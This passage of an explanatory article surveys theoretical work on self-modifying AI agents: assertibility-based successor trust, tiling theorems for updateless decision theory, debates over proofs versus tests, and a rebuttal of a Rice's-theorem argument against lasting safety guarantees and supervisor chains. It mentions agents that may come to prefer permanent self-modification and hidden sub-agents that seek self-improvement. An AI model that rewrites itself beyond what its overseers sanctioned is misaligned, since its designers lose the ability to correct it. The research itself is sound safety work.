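Weaver's agents also share a theory, but instead of counting steps, it replaces soundness with a weaker claim, that everything it proves is assertible, or perfectly justified. The theory can prove this about itself without conflicting with Gödel's second theorem, as long as it can't always infer φ from "φ is assertible". If it could, it would prove its own soundness schema and be inconsistent. So an agent can establish that its successor's conclusions will be justified, but not that they will be true. The designers may well believe that whatever is assertible is true, but they can't give the agents this belief as a general axiom.

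### Agents that maximise expected utility

An agent could also choose actions without proofs, by taking whichever has the highest expected utility according to its beliefs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport ask when such an agent would want to modify itself. A policy specifies what the agent does after each possible observation, and a self-modification forces the agent to respond in a particular way to some later observations. The agent's design "tiles" if the agent never strictly prefers a self-modification to every action that leaves it unchanged.

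Many familiar kinds of agent fail this test. Suppose that a perfect predictor called Omega flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for 10 dollars. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that has already seen heads gains nothing by paying, so under most decision theories it should refuse. Before the flip, though, being the kind of agent that pays is worth 45 dollars on average. An agent that expects to refuse would therefore want to rewrite itself beforehand so that it would pay.

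Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) removes this motive. A UDT agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before making any observations, so it pays.

Demski and colleagues start with UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy in one calculation. They assume a fair world, where a policy's expected utility depends only on how the agent behaves, not on whether it modified itself to behave that way. Every self-modifying policy then has an equally good counterpart that produces the same behaviour without modification, so the agent has no reason to prefer the modification. The proof is short because the agent works out all its future responses at the start and never has to trust a successor. Doing so is unrealistic and goes against the Vingean principle.

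UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time, which is closer to how a real agent would have to work, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or green button, forgets doing so, and then chooses again, knowing this is the second round. It earns 10 dollars for pressing green twice, 5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for a mixture. If it believes it will probably press red in the other round, it presses red in this one. Such an agent might want to rewrite itself to press green. Demski and colleagues can rule out such failures by assuming the agent never faces these traps, but they call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because it amounts to assuming that the agent's decisions are good.

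Their main theorem replaces it with more detailed assumptions about what the agent believes. Each self-modification can change only one later response and cannot force further modifications. Leaving out some detail, the argument is as follows.

1. By a fairness assumption, a self-modification is worth the same as an outwardly identical action without the modification, given that the agent will later make the forced response anyway.
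2. This is worth no more than the best combination of an unmodified action now and a response later.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well if it leaves the later response to a calculation of the best combination, without knowing what the result will be.
4. The agent is certain that its later self's own calculation will give the same result.
5. The agent already knows that its later self will follow this calculation. So the best unmodified action is worth at least as much as the self-modification.

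The third step takes the place of the soundness step for agents that act on proofs, since the agent relies on a decision that it hasn't seen. Demski and colleagues assume that the agent trusts its later choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and admit that the assumption nearly violates the Vingean principle. The argument also requires the agent to have beliefs about its own expectations, which raises problems of self-reference that they leave to future work.

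The theorem also guarantees less than a licence does. It shows only that the agent won't strictly prefer to change itself, which would also be true of an agent with badly wrong beliefs about the world.

Demski has nevertheless lost interest in the Löbian approach, because results about probabilities seem strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious. Demski also thinks expected utility describes agents better than proof does, and would rather prove that a whole system has safety properties and keeps them than prove that every action is safe. Löb-like reasoning might still matter for cooperation between agents, but Demski hopes to replace Löb's theorem there with Payor's lemma, a related result whose proof needs no self-referential sentence.

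A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, weakens the assumption about the later choice. If the agent misjudges the value of that choice, its preference for modifying itself can exceed zero by at most the error, because the other steps don't magnify it. The paper then considers an agent that faces the same kind of decision repeatedly and learns from the results. Under certain conditions, its average error shrinks to zero, and its average preference for self-modification shrinks with it.

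One condition is that the agent's response to one observation gives no information about its response to another. This condition is unnecessary if the agent commits to trying every combination of unmodified responses infinitely often, though less and less frequently. This is risky if one of the combinations is disastrous. An average that tends to zero also allows occasional rounds in which the agent strictly prefers to modify itself, and a single modification might be permanent. Demski and colleagues had already noted that a learning agent can't learn how good a permanent change is, because it never observes all the consequences.

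### Is proof the wrong standard?

Some readers of the 2013 paper doubted that the Löbian obstacle would ever matter for a real AI. They pointed out that all machine learning is self-modification of a sort, and nobody proves anything about each update. Evolution produced people who can plan and rely on their own future reasoning, apparently without solving the problem. And statistical tests can sometimes show that a rewrite is extremely unlikely to fail.

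Defenders of the work reply that people are nowhere near reliable enough to keep the same goals through a billion rewrites, and that they can't read their own source code. Proofs also suit a long line of rewrites better than tests do, because a billion proofs in PA all depend on the single assumption that PA is sound, while each new test could miss a fault. Some statistical methods give guaranteed bounds on the chance of failure, but such a guarantee is itself a theorem, and it usually requires the test cases to resemble the situations in which the new program will run.

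Yudkowsky defends the idealised model with a comparison to chess. He argues that someone who couldn't describe even a program that plays perfectly with unlimited computing power would be too confused about chess to have any hope of building Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion, although the unlimited program is itself very far from Deep Blue. He accepts that self-modifying AI might not be like chess in this respect. Fallenstein and Soares have better evidence that the problem extends beyond proofs, because the button argument also defeats a system that uses probabilities.

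These replies give good reasons to prove things about rewrites, but weaker reasons for the 2013 rule that every action needs a proof that it serves the goal. For example, an AI could prove that a faster search routine gives the same answers as the old one. This is a statement about two programs and doesn't require trust in the theory that the AI reasons in.

Another suggestion is to fix the learning algorithm and let the AI improve only within it, so that no successor needs permission to replace the algorithm. Demski is pessimistic about this because, if nobody understands what the algorithm has learned, nobody can rule out that the system contains agents with their own reasons to improve themselves.

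### An impossibility argument that doesn't use Löb's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita argues that no general AI that keeps modifying itself can have a lasting guarantee of safety. The argument resembles the Löbian obstacle but relies on other theorems, mainly Rice's theorem. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. For example, no algorithm can tell which programs always give an answer.

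Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into the next, and uses Rice's theorem to show that, under certain conditions on the rule, no algorithm can decide which programs stay safe when the rule is applied. Gumbau Mezquita infers that a lasting guarantee is possible only once a system's behaviour has stopped changing.

That inference is mistaken, because a problem that no algorithm can solve for every program may still be easy for a particular one. Suppose that a program counts as safe if it always gives an answer, and that a rule rewrites each program as follows. On any input, the new program first runs the old one on 0. If the result is even, the new program gives the old program's answer to its own input, plus 2. If the result is odd, or there is none, the new program runs forever. This rule meets the paper's conditions, since it makes some safe programs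 unsafe. But if the first program answers 0 to everything, its successors answer 2, then 4, then 6, and so on. The behaviour never stops changing, and PA can prove that every version is safe.

A parent that builds its own successor doesn't need a method that works for all programs, because it can choose a successor that it knows how to prove things about. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this. The Löbian obstacle concerns cases where the parent has chosen the program and understands all of its code, but still can't prove that the program's conclusions will be true.

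Gumbau Mezquita also considers having a second AI supervise the first, a third supervise the second, and so on, but argues that each supervisor must be as general as the system below it, so the one at the top is always uncertified. The first theory in a descending sequence is uncertified too, in that no agent in the line vouches for it, and the designers have to do so instead. But the agents that use the C_n show that, for a goal such as keeping a valve shut, every agent after the first can be backed by a proof, however many there are.
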